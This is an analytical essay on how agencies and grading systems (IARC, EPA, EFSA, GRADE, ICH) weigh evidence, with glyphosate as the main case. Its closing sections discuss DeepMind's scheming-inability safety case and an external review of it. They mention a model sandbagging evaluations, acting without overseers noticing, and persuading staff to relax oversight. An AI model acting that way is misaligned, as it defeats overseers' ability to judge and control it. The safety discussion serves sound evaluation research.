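The best-known disagreement between agencies concerns glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup. In March 2015 an IARC working group classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans (Group 2A). That November EFSA concluded that it was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans", and all but one of the national experts in its review agreed. The EPA described it as "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" in a detailed assessment that it revised in 2017.

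| | IARC, 2015 | EFSA, 2015 | EPA, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | Glyphosate and the products that contain it | Glyphosate alone | Mainly glyphosate alone |
| Human evidence | Limited | Very limited | Unable to decide about non-Hodgkin lymphoma |
| Animal evidence | Sufficient | No evidence that it causes cancer | Tumours not due to glyphosate |
| DNA damage | Strong evidence | Unlikely | No convincing evidence in live mammals given it by mouth |

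EFSA's disagreement with IARC was real, because EFSA used the word "hazard" and so wasn't only assessing risk. People often explain the different conclusions by saying that IARC assesses hazard and regulators assess risk. That explanation does fit a fourth body, the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues. It concluded in 2016 that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet, which is compatible with IARC's conclusion.

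However, the agencies asked somewhat different questions. IARC also assessed commercial weedkillers, which contain other chemicals that help glyphosate get into plants. Some of those chemicals are more toxic than glyphosate. EFSA assessed glyphosate alone and left the commercial products to national authorities. This difference could explain part of the dispute over DNA damage, but not the dispute over the main animal studies, in which rats and mice ate glyphosate without the other ingredients.

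The agencies also admitted different studies. IARC uses only publicly available research, while EFSA and the EPA could also use unpublished studies that companies had submitted. The EPA counted 15 acceptable animal cancer studies in its own assessment and eight in IARC's. For DNA damage the difference was even more important. Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist, reported in *Environmental Sciences Europe* in 2019 that the EPA had relied mostly on unpublished company studies, 99% of which were negative. IARC had relied mostly on published studies, 70% of which were positive. (Benbrook had been a paid expert witness for people suing Monsanto.)

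Preferring published work doesn't exclude the manufacturer's influence. In 2025 a journal retracted a much-cited review of glyphosate's safety over Monsanto's undisclosed role in it. Publication bias may also have inflated the share of positive results among the published studies. Neither set of studies was obviously the right one to rely on.

Even when the agencies used the same animal study, they could choose different statistical tests. In a 1983 study for Monsanto, researchers gave male mice one of three doses of glyphosate or none. The numbers with kidney tumours were:

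| Daily dose (mg per kg of body weight) | Mice with kidney tumours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 49 |
| 157 | 0 of 49 |
| 814 | 1 of 50 |
| 4,841 | 3 of 50 |

A *trend test* checks whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. If glyphosate had no effect, a trend at least this strong would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so the result is statistically significant by the usual 5% standard. A *pairwise test* compares one dose with no dose. Here the difference was three tumours in 50 mice against one in 49, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 32% of the time. IARC's experts relied on the trend, while EFSA and the EPA gave weight to the lack of a significant pairwise difference.

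The trend test is better suited to a rare tumour because it uses all 198 mice. But the result still depends on five animals. Researchers who test many organs in many studies will also find some significant trends by chance. EFSA and the EPA also looked at how often untreated mice in other studies developed the same tumours, and whether the result recurred in similar experiments.

Another of their reasons for discounting the kidney tumours was the highest dose, which was nearly five times the 1,000 milligrams per kilogram that regulators generally consider high enough for such a study. Tumours at extreme doses are relevant to hazard unless the dose caused them by overwhelming the animal, but they matter much less to someone deciding whether ordinary use is safe. So the question an assessor chose also affected how much weight they gave the same tumours.

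The agencies disagreed about mechanisms partly because they trusted different experiments. IARC gave weight to signs of DNA damage and oxidative stress in human cells and animals, and to a study that found more chromosome damage in people after spraying nearby. EFSA and the EPA relied more on standard tests of the pure substance and were sceptical of effects that appeared only at very high doses or with commercial products.

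The assessors' ratings of the human evidence, "limited" and "very limited", were close. IARC chose "limited" because some case–control studies found more non-Hodgkin lymphoma (a group of blood cancers) among people who had used glyphosate, while a large cohort study of pesticide users did not. Most of the difference in the final labels came from the animal and mechanistic studies. Under IARC's present table, a critic who rejected only the animal evidence would still put glyphosate in 2A. To bring it down to 2B, the critic would also have to reject the "strong" rating for the mechanistic evidence.

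### The court's ruling on the EPA

The EPA's own 2005 guidelines covered these choices. They treat a significant result in either a trend test or a pairwise test as enough to reject chance as the explanation. In December 2016 the agency asked a panel of outside scientists to review its draft assessment, and some members complained that the agency had not followed the guidelines. Although the panel members all had the same draft and guidelines, some agreed with "not likely to be carcinogenic", while others thought "suggestive evidence" was the right descriptor.

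The EPA relied on its conclusion in a 2020 interim decision to keep glyphosate on the market. Environmental and farmworker groups sued. In June 2022 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled that the EPA lacked substantial evidence for its conclusion that glyphosate was "not likely" to cause cancer. The agency had said it couldn't determine from the human studies whether glyphosate was linked to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, which was hard to reconcile with that conclusion. It had also departed from its guidelines when it discounted tumours in animals. The judges set aside the part of the decision on human health, but they did not find that glyphosate causes cancer.

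The EPA withdrew the rest of the interim decision that September. It said that its scientific findings had not changed, and it later planned to publish a new decision in 2026. After another favourable review by EFSA, the European Union renewed its approval of glyphosate in 2023 for ten years. IARC kept glyphosate in Group 2A. At the start of 2026, the same agencies were therefore on the same sides of the dispute as in 2015.

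### What a rule can settle

Common rules could have removed some of this disagreement. The agencies could have agreed to assess glyphosate separately from the products that contain it, to accept the same studies, and to treat a significant trend as worth explaining even without a significant pairwise difference. They would then have started with the same list of tumours. A common search procedure would have prevented many of the gaps that Rudén found in the trichloroethylene assessments.

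A rule for combining judgements, such as IARC's table, removes another source of disagreement. Berkman and colleagues' reviewers had more freedom at this step, and their overall grades varied widely. But a fixed table can't correct for disagreement about the grades that go into it. Martin, Bladier and colleagues (2018), in *Weight of Evidence for Hazard Identification*, scored 24 methods from 1 to 4 on how precise their instructions to assessors are. IARC's method scored 2 for judging individual studies and 2 for analysing a set of similar ones. GRADE scored 4 for the first and 2 for the second. These scores are the opinions of Martin, Bladier and colleagues, and no one appears to have given two IARC working groups the same studies and measured how often their grades matched.

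For assessors to agree, they also have to follow the rules. Cochrane, an international network that publishes reviews of medical research, uses GRADE. *Assessing imprecision in Cochrane systematic reviews* applied the GRADE handbook's instructions on imprecision to published Cochrane reviews and reached a different judgement from the original reviewers in 30% of them. Agreement was only moderate (kappa = 0.43), even with written instructions.

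Other disagreements would remain under any reasonable rule. Experts can agree to consider confounding and still differ about whether farmers' exposure to other pesticides explains their lymphomas. They can agree that tumours at extreme doses may be irrelevant and still differ about whether a particular tumour is. *The hazards of hazard identification in environmental epidemiology* (Saracci, 2017) describes the process as "judgmental, but not arbitrary". A rule can at least require experts to say which judgement they made and why. Because the EPA had given its reasons, the court could identify a gap between them and the agency's conclusion.

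Regulators could reduce disagreement further by making the rules stricter, but their conclusions wouldn't necessarily be more accurate. If every agency ignored tumours unless a pairwise test was significant, they would agree more often but miss some real carcinogens. A strict rule makes sense for choosing a statistical test, for example, because experts can compare the errors each option produces, but less sense where the right answer depends on details that the people who wrote the rule couldn't foresee.

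### Two assessors and one AI model

There seems to be no published case of two organisations separately using largely the same evidence to judge whether an AI model had reached a capability threshold. OpenAI and Irregular both tested Astra, but with different tasks, tools and internet access, so we can't tell from their work whether two groups with the same results would have drawn the same conclusion.

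The closest published example is about risk. In October 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model might act against its developers' intentions and contribute to a later catastrophe. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. But METR had read Anthropic's argument before forming its own view, and the outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case had also read the developer's argument first. Such reviewers can find errors in an argument, but their agreement is weaker evidence than if people who had seen only the test results reached the same conclusion.

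Berkman and colleagues used only 22 reviewers and material from two existing reviews to measure how often experienced people disagree about medical evidence. Without a similar study of AI evaluators, we don't know how likely a second panel given OpenAI's evidence would have been to conclude that Astra "meets" the Critical threshold, rather than that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that it does.

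## Do the conclusions survive better evidence?

Two panels can agree and both be wrong, so checking a conclusion requires comparing it with a later and better result. One comparison isn't enough, because a grade such as "moderate certainty" allows for some mistakes, just as a forecast of a 70% chance of rain allows for some dry days. Such forecasts are unreliable only if it rains on far more or far fewer than 70% of the days they cover.

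A fair test of a grading system therefore needs many graded conclusions, a result from better evidence to compare with each one, and a statement of how often conclusions in each grade should hold up. *Calibration* is how closely those stated rates match the actual rates. *Discrimination* is how well the grades separate the conclusions that hold up from those that don't. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is well calibrated but has no discrimination.

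OpenAI hasn't published how often a "cannot rule out" finding should become a "meets" finding, so no one could check its calibration even with a hundred cases like Astra's.

### Tests of GRADE

GRADE doesn't attach percentages to its certainty levels either. But in one survey, 208 experts who write or use medical reviews expected at least 86% of high-certainty results to remain stable as new studies appeared, and at most 33% of very-low-certainty results to do so.

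Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, tested these expectations on 50 sets of trials from Cochrane reviews, each with more than eight randomised trials and a high rating. They treated the final result of each set as the truth, then reconstructed what reviewers would have seen earlier, for example after the first four trials, which gave 160 partial sets of evidence. Pairs of professional reviewers, who didn't know the final results, rated each partial set under the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's version of GRADE. An early result counted as stable if its statistical significance didn't change and the size of the effect stayed similar.

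Gartlehner and colleagues found that only 71% to 76% of the high-certainty results were stable, depending on how they defined "similar". Even under the strictest definition, 54% of the very-low-certainty results were stable. Stability clearly matched expectations only for the moderate grade.

They measured discrimination with the *C index*. If we pick one stable and one unstable result at random, the C index is the probability that the stable one has the higher grade, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and GRADE scored between 0.56 and 0.58. That is poor, but the best score GRADE could realistically have achieved was far below 1, partly because a system with only four grades produces many ties. Suppose 86% of the high, 71% of the moderate, 60% of the low and 33% of the very low results had been stable, which is within the range the experts expected. The C index for this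 sample would still have been only about 0.66.

Two features of the design probably made the early results look more stable than they usually are. The final results included the early trials, so the two were bound to agree to some extent. And every question in the sample was one that researchers eventually answered well. Early evidence on such questions may have been weak mainly because there was little of it, whereas much weak evidence in medicine is also biased. Both features could help explain why so many results with very low certainty held up, but neither explains why so many high-certainty results didn't. Only 17 of the 160 sets had a high rating, though, so that figure is itself uncertain. (Gartlehner belongs to the GRADE working group, so he had no obvious interest in an unfavourable result.)

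Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low‐quality evidence*, compared the original and updated versions of 207 Cochrane reviews. They reported that the odds of an evidence rating changing were 2.1 times as high for low or very low ratings as for moderate or high ones.

That number describes changes in the rating, not in the estimated effect of the treatment. It also seems to be the number of ratings that rose divided by the number that fell, because the study's statistical test compares those two numbers. (Among the reviews with usable effect sizes, 33 ratings rose and 16 fell.) If most of the reviews started with low ratings, more ratings would have risen than fallen even if low and high ratings were equally likely to change.

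Djulbegovic and colleagues found no systematic difference in the effects themselves. On average, the estimates barely moved, whether the rating had gone up or down. But the range of uncertainty was wide, especially for the 16 reviews whose ratings fell, and 71 of the updates had added only one trial.

GRADE did better in a follow-up study. *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 reviews of randomised trials that had gained new data.

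| Original certainty | Reviews | Same direction and statistical significance after the update |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

The high grade clearly stands out, but the three lower grades don't follow the expected order. This may be partly because of how the researchers defined stability. A very small trial with a very wide confidence interval will usually find nothing significant, and if the next small trial also finds nothing significant, the result counts as stable even though the trials provide little information.

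Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues used a different definition and found a different pattern in what appear to be the same 150 reviews. Their conference abstract, *What is the probability that higher vs lower quality of evidence represents true effects estimates?*, counted an estimate as probably true if it changed by less than a set margin. With a 10% margin, the share of such estimates fell steadily with each step down in certainty. With a 5% margin, they could distinguish only high certainty, where 53% of estimates were probably true, from all lower levels, where 25% were.

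Calling these estimates "true" goes too far, because trials that share a bias can keep producing the same wrong result. A low rating because of risk of bias could then be justified, even though no update would show it.

These studies also can't test GRADE's biggest distinction, between randomised and observational evidence, because Cochrane reviews contain mostly randomised trials. Hormone replacement therapy is a famous case in favour of that distinction. Observational studies suggested that it cut heart attacks by 40% to 50%, and doctors recommended it to millions of women before a large randomised trial found the opposite. But famous reversals don't show how often observational results fail. For now, readers can reasonably expect high-certainty results to last longer than the others, but the difference between "moderate" and "low" is not much help in predicting which results will change.

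### Predictions about rat studies

Drug regulators ran a test whose answers nobody could know in advance. Before a company can sell a drug that people will take for six months or more, it usually has to give the drug to rats for two years and look for tumours. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and companies agree on common rules for testing medicines, wanted to know whether existing evidence could sometimes replace this study.

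In an earlier analysis of 289 drugs whose rat results were already known, researchers correctly classified 92% of the drugs that didn't cause tumours in rats and 98% of those that did. These rates looked promising, but finding rules that fit known results is much easier than predicting new ones.

*ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which companies had to make their predictions first, without using any results from the two-year rat study. For each drug, the company weighed the evidence it had, including how the drug worked, its effects on hormones and DNA, and any changes in the organs of rats after six months, and put the drug in one of four categories. Up to five regulators reviewed each prediction separately, without knowing the name of the company or the drug. They later judged the results of the rat study without looking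 at the prediction.

Companies submitted 49 predictions, 45 of which had complete results. A drug appears in one of the table's two "no need for a rat study" categories if at least one regulator accepted the company's proposal.

| Category | Companies' choice | Regulators' choice (unanimous) | Rats developed tumours | No tumours | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to cause cancer in humans | 3 | 3 (1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
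| Uncertain, so the rat study is needed | 11 | 18 (15) | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Tumours likely in rats but not in humans, no need for a rat study | 14 | 12 (7) | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Tumours unlikely in either, no need for a rat study | 17 | 12 (5) | 1 | 9 | 2 |

Bourcier and colleagues don't give an overall accuracy rate, and "uncertain" can't be scored as right or wrong. For the 24 drugs in the bottom two rows, the predictions about rats were clearly right for 13, clearly wrong for six and unclear for five.

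Predictions of no tumours did fairly well. They were right for nine of 12 drugs, whereas only 15 of the other 33 drugs caused no tumours. Of the 12 drugs predicted to cause tumours, only four did, which is a poor result because the rate was the same, one in three, among the drugs that regulators had called uncertain. Some rats also developed tumours in organs where nobody had expected them.

Bourcier and colleagues argue that a missing tumour doesn't contradict the prediction, because the prediction was only a probability. That is a fair defence for any one drug, but drugs classed as "highly likely" to cause tumours in rats should do so more than a third of the time. Bourcier and colleagues do accept that predictions of tumours were less reliable than predictions of none.

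The most worrying mistake concerned a heart drug that the company and all the regulators expected to be harmless. Rats developed cancer of the uterus at only about twice the exposure expected in patients. The six-month study had already shown heavier uteruses at those doses, but no one had recognised this as a warning. The drug was one of only five that the regulators unanimously put in the bottom row. None of the seven drugs they disagreed about in that row clearly caused tumours, so unanimous judgements were no more reliable than disputed ones here, although the numbers are very small.

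Nobody would have discovered this mistake without the rat study. The regulators had recorded the prediction, so they could also learn from the mistake, and they now treat a change in reproductive organ weight as a possible sign of cancer risk.

Companies wanted to skip the rat study more often than regulators did. They proposed skipping it for 31 drugs. The regulators all agreed on 12, split on another 12 and all refused on seven. Of those seven drugs, four caused no tumours, two did and one was unclear, which is close to the mix in the whole sample. The refusals weren't necessarily mistakes, because the regulators were mostly objecting to missing information, but the similar mix suggests that they couldn't tell which of the doubtful drugs would cause tumours.

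The regulators called eight of the rat studies unclear, but the companies had reported seven of those as negative. If a prediction of "no tumours" can be right or wrong depending on who reads the slides and tables, even a careful prospective test can't give an exact accuracy rate.

Bourcier and colleagues used the 12 unanimous agreements to estimate that drug companies could avoid about 27% of two-year rat studies. But the companies chose which drugs to enter, and the ICH had particularly encouraged them to submit ones that seemed not to need the study, so the true share for all drugs could be lower. Rat studies also can't confirm regulators' judgements about human risk, though those judgements may well be right. When tumours appeared in the "rats but not humans" group, regulators still thought the risk to people was low, either because of how the tumours arose or because the doses were far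 above what patients would take.

In 2022 the ICH changed its guideline, S1B(R1), to let companies argue for skipping the two-year rat study. Bassan, Steigerwalt and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a pragmatic consensus procedure supporting the ICH S1B(R1) weight of evidence*, explain that companies must now decide whether cancer in humans is likely, unlikely or uncertain, and run the study if it is uncertain. The evidence supports this modest change. Van der Laan, Bourcier and colleagues (2021), in *The ICH S1 Regulatory Testing Paradigm of Carcinogenicity in rats*, had acknowledged that the rat study was still the right choice for a significant number of drugs.

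### Five agents that IARC reclassified

Nobody can test IARC's categories this way, because IARC doesn't attach probabilities to them. IARC also tends to re-evaluate an agent when new studies suggest its category might change, so the agents it re-evaluates aren't a fair sample. But individual cases can show which kinds of evidence turned out to be fragile.

| Agent | Change | Evidence that moved it |
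|---|---|---|
| Saccharin, a sweetener | 2B to 3 (1999) | Mechanistic: high doses cause bladder tumours in rats because of the composition of rat urine |
| DEHP, a chemical that softens plastic | 2B to 3 (2000) | Mechanistic: liver tumours in rodents seemed to depend on a receptor that works differently in humans |
| DEHP | 3 to 2B (2011) | Mechanistic: mice without that receptor also developed liver tumours |
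| Coffee | 2B to 3 (2016) | Human: newer studies did not consistently find more bladder cancer |
| Acrylonitrile | 2A to 2B (1999) | Human: newer studies of workers did not confirm an increase in lung cancer |
| Acrylonitrile | 2B to 1 (2024) | Human: longer follow-up of workers did find an increase |
| Atrazine, a weedkiller | 2B to 3 (1999) | Mechanistic: mammary tumours in rats came from a hormonal change that does not occur in women |
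| Atrazine | 3 to 2A (2025) | Mainly human: a link with one type of non-Hodgkin lymphoma |

The old category should have led people to expect some of these changes. IARC had put coffee in 2B because of limited evidence linking it to bladder cancer. Smoking could have explained that link, as it did the apparent link with pancreatic cancer. When better studies found no consistent link, IARC's original caution looked justified.

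Acrylonitrile is a more awkward case, because IARC first moved it in the wrong direction. IARC used data on the same group of about 25,000 American workers in both decisions. By the second decision, researchers had followed the workers for about two more decades, and many more of them had died of lung cancer. The experts in 1999 had good reason to prefer the newer studies to the older ones, but the newer studies had not yet followed workers for long enough.

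IARC moved saccharin, DEHP and atrazine down to Group 3 because experts thought that the way each chemical caused tumours in animals didn't apply to people. Only saccharin has stayed there. For DEHP, the experts had good evidence of one mechanism in rodents but underestimated the chance of another. Atrazine left Group 3 for a different reason. The explanation for the rats' mammary tumours may still be correct, but it could never have ruled out another kind of cancer. In 2025 IARC also found strong mechanistic evidence for atrazine from experimental systems, but under its classification table this and the animal evidence would have been enough only for Group 2B.

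Three cases are far too few to estimate a failure rate, especially since we picked them because their categories changed. Still, experts who argue that a mechanism is irrelevant to humans seem to need both good evidence about that mechanism and a reason to think it accounts for all the harm the chemical could do.

### Can the key characteristics pick out carcinogens?

Mechanistic evidence can also push an agent up, so it matters whether harmless chemicals have IARC's key characteristics too.

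In a 2017 paper in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, Richard Becker and colleagues tested whether laboratory results could separate chemicals that the EPA had classified as posing a cancer hazard from those it had classified as not posing one. The results came from ToxCast and Tox21, two US government programmes that run many automated tests on thousands of chemicals. IARC's experts had already matched many of these tests to seven of the ten key characteristics. Becker and colleagues tried each characteristic alone and in combination, using both standard statistics and machine learning, and did no better than chance.

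The American Chemistry Council, which represents US chemical companies, employed Becker and funded the work. Its members have an interest in weakening a method that can raise a chemical's classification. That is a reason to check the analysis carefully, but it doesn't show that the result is wrong.

A better defence of the key characteristics is that the test covered only a small part of what IARC's experts do. Weihsueh Chiu and colleagues, who had worked with these data in IARC evaluations, reported in 2018 that the ToxCast tests substantially covered only five of the ten characteristics. Many of the tests use cells that can't process chemicals as the liver does, so they can miss a substance that becomes harmful only after the body changes it. IARC's experts use the automated results to supplement published studies of people, animals and cells. They use the characteristics to organise evidence,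 and don't claim that a chemical with a certain number of them must be a carcinogen.

The reply about coverage is convincing, and Becker and colleagues' result shouldn't count for much against a full IARC review. The point about organising evidence is weaker, because an agent can change category when experts find strong evidence of key characteristics. At that step, IARC is using the characteristics to judge how likely the agent is to cause cancer.

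A better test would give experts the full mechanistic literature on a set of chemicals, some carcinogenic and some apparently harmless, with the names and cancer results removed. The experts would grade each chemical, and the researchers would compare the grades with the cancer results. This test would be hard to do well, because scientists publish far more about chemicals they already suspect, and an expert might recognise a famous carcinogen from its mechanism. The EPA's labels, which Becker and colleagues used as the right answers, are also only graded conclusions, and most of them depend on studies in rats and mice.

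## Can any of these systems conclude that a hazard is absent?

A fair test of the key characteristics would need chemicals known to be harmless, and IARC keeps no list of those. It once had a category, Group 4, for agents "probably not carcinogenic to humans". After more than 1,000 evaluations, the category held only caprolactam, a chemical used to make nylon.

### Group 4 and caprolactam

Under IARC's old rules, an agent could enter Group 4 in two ways. The stricter one required evidence suggesting a lack of carcinogenicity in both humans and animals. The other allowed missing or inadequate human evidence if the animal evidence suggested a lack of carcinogenicity and a broad range of other results strongly supported that conclusion.

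Caprolactam qualified in the second way. IARC's *Caprolactam* (1999) lists no human studies and reports no increase in tumours among mice and rats that ate the chemical. When IARC first reviewed caprolactam in 1979, nobody had tested whether it causes cancer. The US National Toxicology Program published a feeding study in 1982, and IARC relied on it in all three later reviews. So even IARC's only negative classification depended mostly on a single programme's work with rodents.

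The preamble that took effect in January 2019 (IARC 2019) has no Group 4, so the same evidence would now put caprolactam in Group 3, "not classifiable".

IARC states that Group 3 is not a finding that an agent is safe or doesn't cause cancer. Atrazine, for example, spent 26 years in Group 3 before IARC moved it to Group 2A. But the experts may add a sentence saying that a Group 3 agent has been well studied and shows no evidence of carcinogenic activity. The conditions for adding it are nearly the same as the old conditions for Group 4. IARC therefore removed the Group 4 label but kept the finding as an optional sentence.

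### How much a clean study can exclude

IARC's experts can conclude that human evidence suggests a lack of carcinogenicity only if the confidence intervals are narrow, with an upper limit close to or below the value for "no effect". Narrow intervals require a lot of data, so studies that found nothing are not enough by themselves.

Suppose researchers expect 100 cases of lung cancer in a group of workers and find exactly 100. The 95% confidence interval still runs from about 19% fewer cases than expected to 22% more. The result therefore can't rule out an 18% increase, which is what IARC estimated for bowel cancer from eating 50 grams of processed meat a day. To lower the upper limit to 5% more than expected, the researchers would need about 1,600 cases.

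Even then, IARC limits the conclusion to the cancers, populations, life stages, exposure levels and length of observation that the studies covered. For animals, it limits the conclusion to the species, tumour sites, ages and doses studied. It adds that studies can never exclude a very small risk.

Such a conclusion can be narrow, as it was for coffee. In 2016, IARC reviewed more than 1,000 studies and found evidence suggesting a lack of carcinogenicity for five cancers, including liver and breast cancer. The evidence was inadequate for more than 20 others, so IARC placed coffee in Group 3.

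Negative mechanistic results count for even less, since IARC gives them the same grade as no results at all.

### Was IARC too reluctant to say "probably not"?

Smith and Perfetti (2019) argued in *An approximated one-quarter of IARC Group 3 (unclassifiable) chemicals fit more appropriately* that Group 4 was nearly empty because IARC's experts didn't want to use it. Carr Smith worked for Albemarle, a chemical manufacturer, and Thomas Perfetti for his own consulting firm. They declared no conflicts of interest.

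They randomly sampled 100 of the 499 Group 3 agents and looked for three warning signs: chemical structures common among carcinogens, mutations in a standard test on bacteria, and cancer-like changes in cultured cells. They reported that 24 had none of them and concluded that about 120 of the 499 could reasonably have gone into Group 4.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because Smith and Perfetti's standard was much lower than IARC's. Group 4 required evidence suggesting a lack of cancer in animals, but 62 of the 100 agents had inadequate animal data or none. Smith and Perfetti also accepted an agent even if nobody had run the test on cultured cells. They report that 204 of 331 chemicals that caused no mutations in bacteria still gave rats or mice tumours.

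The count of 24 is also doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, Smith and Perfetti report that only 15 of the 100 agents lacked a suspicious structure, so 24 can't have lacked all three signs.

A simpler reason Group 4 was nearly empty is that IARC chooses agents that people are exposed to and that someone already suspects of causing cancer, so it seldom reviews one that is likely to be harmless.

In *The Revised IARC Monographs Preamble Fails to Meet Current Scientific Benchmarks*, the American Chemistry Council objected to the removal of Group 4, complaining that IARC would now never conclude that an agent poses no hazard, however much data there was. The Council overlooks the optional sentence, but it is right that the classification no longer separates a well-tested chemical from one that scientists have barely studied. Smith and Perfetti point out that a company abandoning a useful chemical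 because of an overcautious classification may replace it with something worse.

But the category had only one member in 32 years, so it informed few people. "Probably not carcinogenic" also sounds as if the agent is safe, although the evidence covers only certain cancers and doses. Dropping the label was reasonable, but IARC could meet most of the objection by requiring the sentence whenever an agent qualifies for it.

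### The EPA and GRADE

The EPA has a label for the absence of a cancer hazard, "Not Likely to Be Carcinogenic to Humans", and a separate one, "Inadequate Information", for chemicals with few studies. It can limit "not likely" to one route of exposure, such as swallowing, or to low doses.

A regulator that licenses pesticides needs to be able to conclude that a hazard is absent, but it also has an incentive to do so too early. The court that reviewed the EPA's glyphosate decision found that the evidence didn't support the agency's classification of the chemical as "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans."

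GRADE separates the two situations by the width of the confidence interval. Suppose a change of 10 deaths per 1,000 is the smallest that matters, and two sets of trials each find no average difference. Either result could be reported as "no significant difference". In the first, the interval runs from 5 fewer deaths per 1,000 to 5 more. If the trials have no other problems, reviewers can be highly certain that the treatment has little or no effect. In the second, the interval runs from 60 fewer to 60 more, so their certainty is low and the treatment could prevent or cause many deaths.

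| | Well tested, no effect found | Barely tested |
|---|---|---|
| IARC | Group 3, perhaps with an extra sentence | Group 3 |
| EPA | Not likely to be carcinogenic | Inadequate information |
| GRADE | High certainty of little or no effect | Low or very low certainty |

People do confuse inconclusive evidence with evidence of no effect. In January 2023, Tom Jefferson and colleagues updated a Cochrane review of ways to slow the spread of respiratory viruses. In community trials, the risk of laboratory-confirmed flu or covid-19 with masks was 1.01 times the risk without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.72 to 1.42. Masks could therefore have prevented more than a quarter of infections or increased them by two-fifths. Many commentators said the review showed that masks don't work. In March, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called this misleading and said the results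 were "inconclusive".

Jefferson and colleagues had encouraged the mistake by rating the certainty as moderate and writing in the review that masks "probably" make little or no difference. Under Core GRADE, an interval that includes both an important benefit and an important harm should usually reduce the rating to low.

### What zero successes can show

The same problem arises when an AI model fails every attempt at a dangerous task. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability that it fails *n* independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

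upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than about 20 attempts, this is close to 3 ÷ *n*.

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | 3 ÷ *n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

A model that fails 30 times out of 30 could still succeed about 10% of the time. At that rate, someone who tried 20 times would have an 88% chance of at least one success.

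Small samples limit toxicologists in the same way. If none of 50 rats develops a tumour, the true rate could still be almost 6%, which would be disastrous in a human population. Toxicologists give rats very high doses partly because a larger effect is easier to detect in a small group.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble the ones that matter. Thirty attempts at one task show little about other tasks. If a model fails 11 unrelated tasks, the upper bound on its success rate for tasks of that sort is 24%. If the 11 tasks test only three different abilities, the bound is closer to 63%.

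### DeepMind's safety case

Developers rely on negative findings whenever they make an inability argument. In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit one about *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. They presented it as a *safety case* for using the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model internally. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

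The conclusion was that the model could not cause severe harm in this setting, even if its goals conflicted with its developers'. It rested on two premises:

- To cause severe harm, such a model would need both *stealth* (the ability to act without its overseers noticing) at the level of the most skilled humans and basic *situational awareness* (knowing about itself and its surroundings, and being able to use that knowledge).
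    - The claim about stealth assumes that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm, and that oversight of AI will be at least as good.
    - The claim about awareness relies on expert opinion.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
    - On stealth, it did worse than people on tests meant to reflect what scheming would require.
    - On awareness, it failed tests that a model with basic awareness should pass.

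If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. Lacking either ability is enough, so the argument can still hold if we are wrong about one of them. Suppose we are 80% confident that the model lacks stealth and 80% confident that it lacks awareness. If these judgements are independent, we can be 96% confident that it lacks at least one. But a single flaw could undermine both judgements, for example if the model deliberately did badly on every test (known as *sandbagging*). In the worst case, our confidence would stay at 80%.

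### The external review

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined whether the argument holds. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months and had little contact with DeepMind. They looked for ways to show that the system was unsafe, to counter a developer's tendency to favour its own argument. They also held the safety case to the standard for a real deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make one.

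They rejected the first premise as unproven. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a software error. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a bad change, without anyone needing to hide it.

The Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and both it and the CrowdStrike failure were accidents. The CrowdStrike failure is still a good counterexample. A bad update got past ordinary controls without anyone intending it, so a scheming model might need only moderate stealth to get one through deliberately.

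The reviewers also doubted that a model needs both awareness and stealth. A model with little awareness might get the information it lacks from its instructions, and one with little stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight.

For the second premise, they asked whether the test results were more likely if each claim was true than if it was false. They answered on a five-step scale from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation".

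| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The model does poorly on the tests | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
| The tests reflect the ability that matters | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| The model lacks the ability in deployment | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

The ratings fall towards the bottom of the table because the same failures could have other explanations. DeepMind mostly tested the model by itself, in single sessions. In real use, a model may have tools, a memory of earlier work and software that breaks a task into steps, and these could provide some of the missing stealth or awareness. A model could also fail an awareness test because it is bad at using tools. The tests were also less varied than they looked, since nine of the 11 awareness tasks tested essentially the same ability.

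### Why the reviewers gave no numbers

A likelihood ratio answers the reviewers' question, but they declined to publish any. Barrett and colleagues gave three reasons. First, any figures would have been highly subjective. Second, the tests overlapped, so nobody could simply multiply their ratios. Third, the main dispute was about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to deployment. More exact arithmetic wouldn't settle that dispute.

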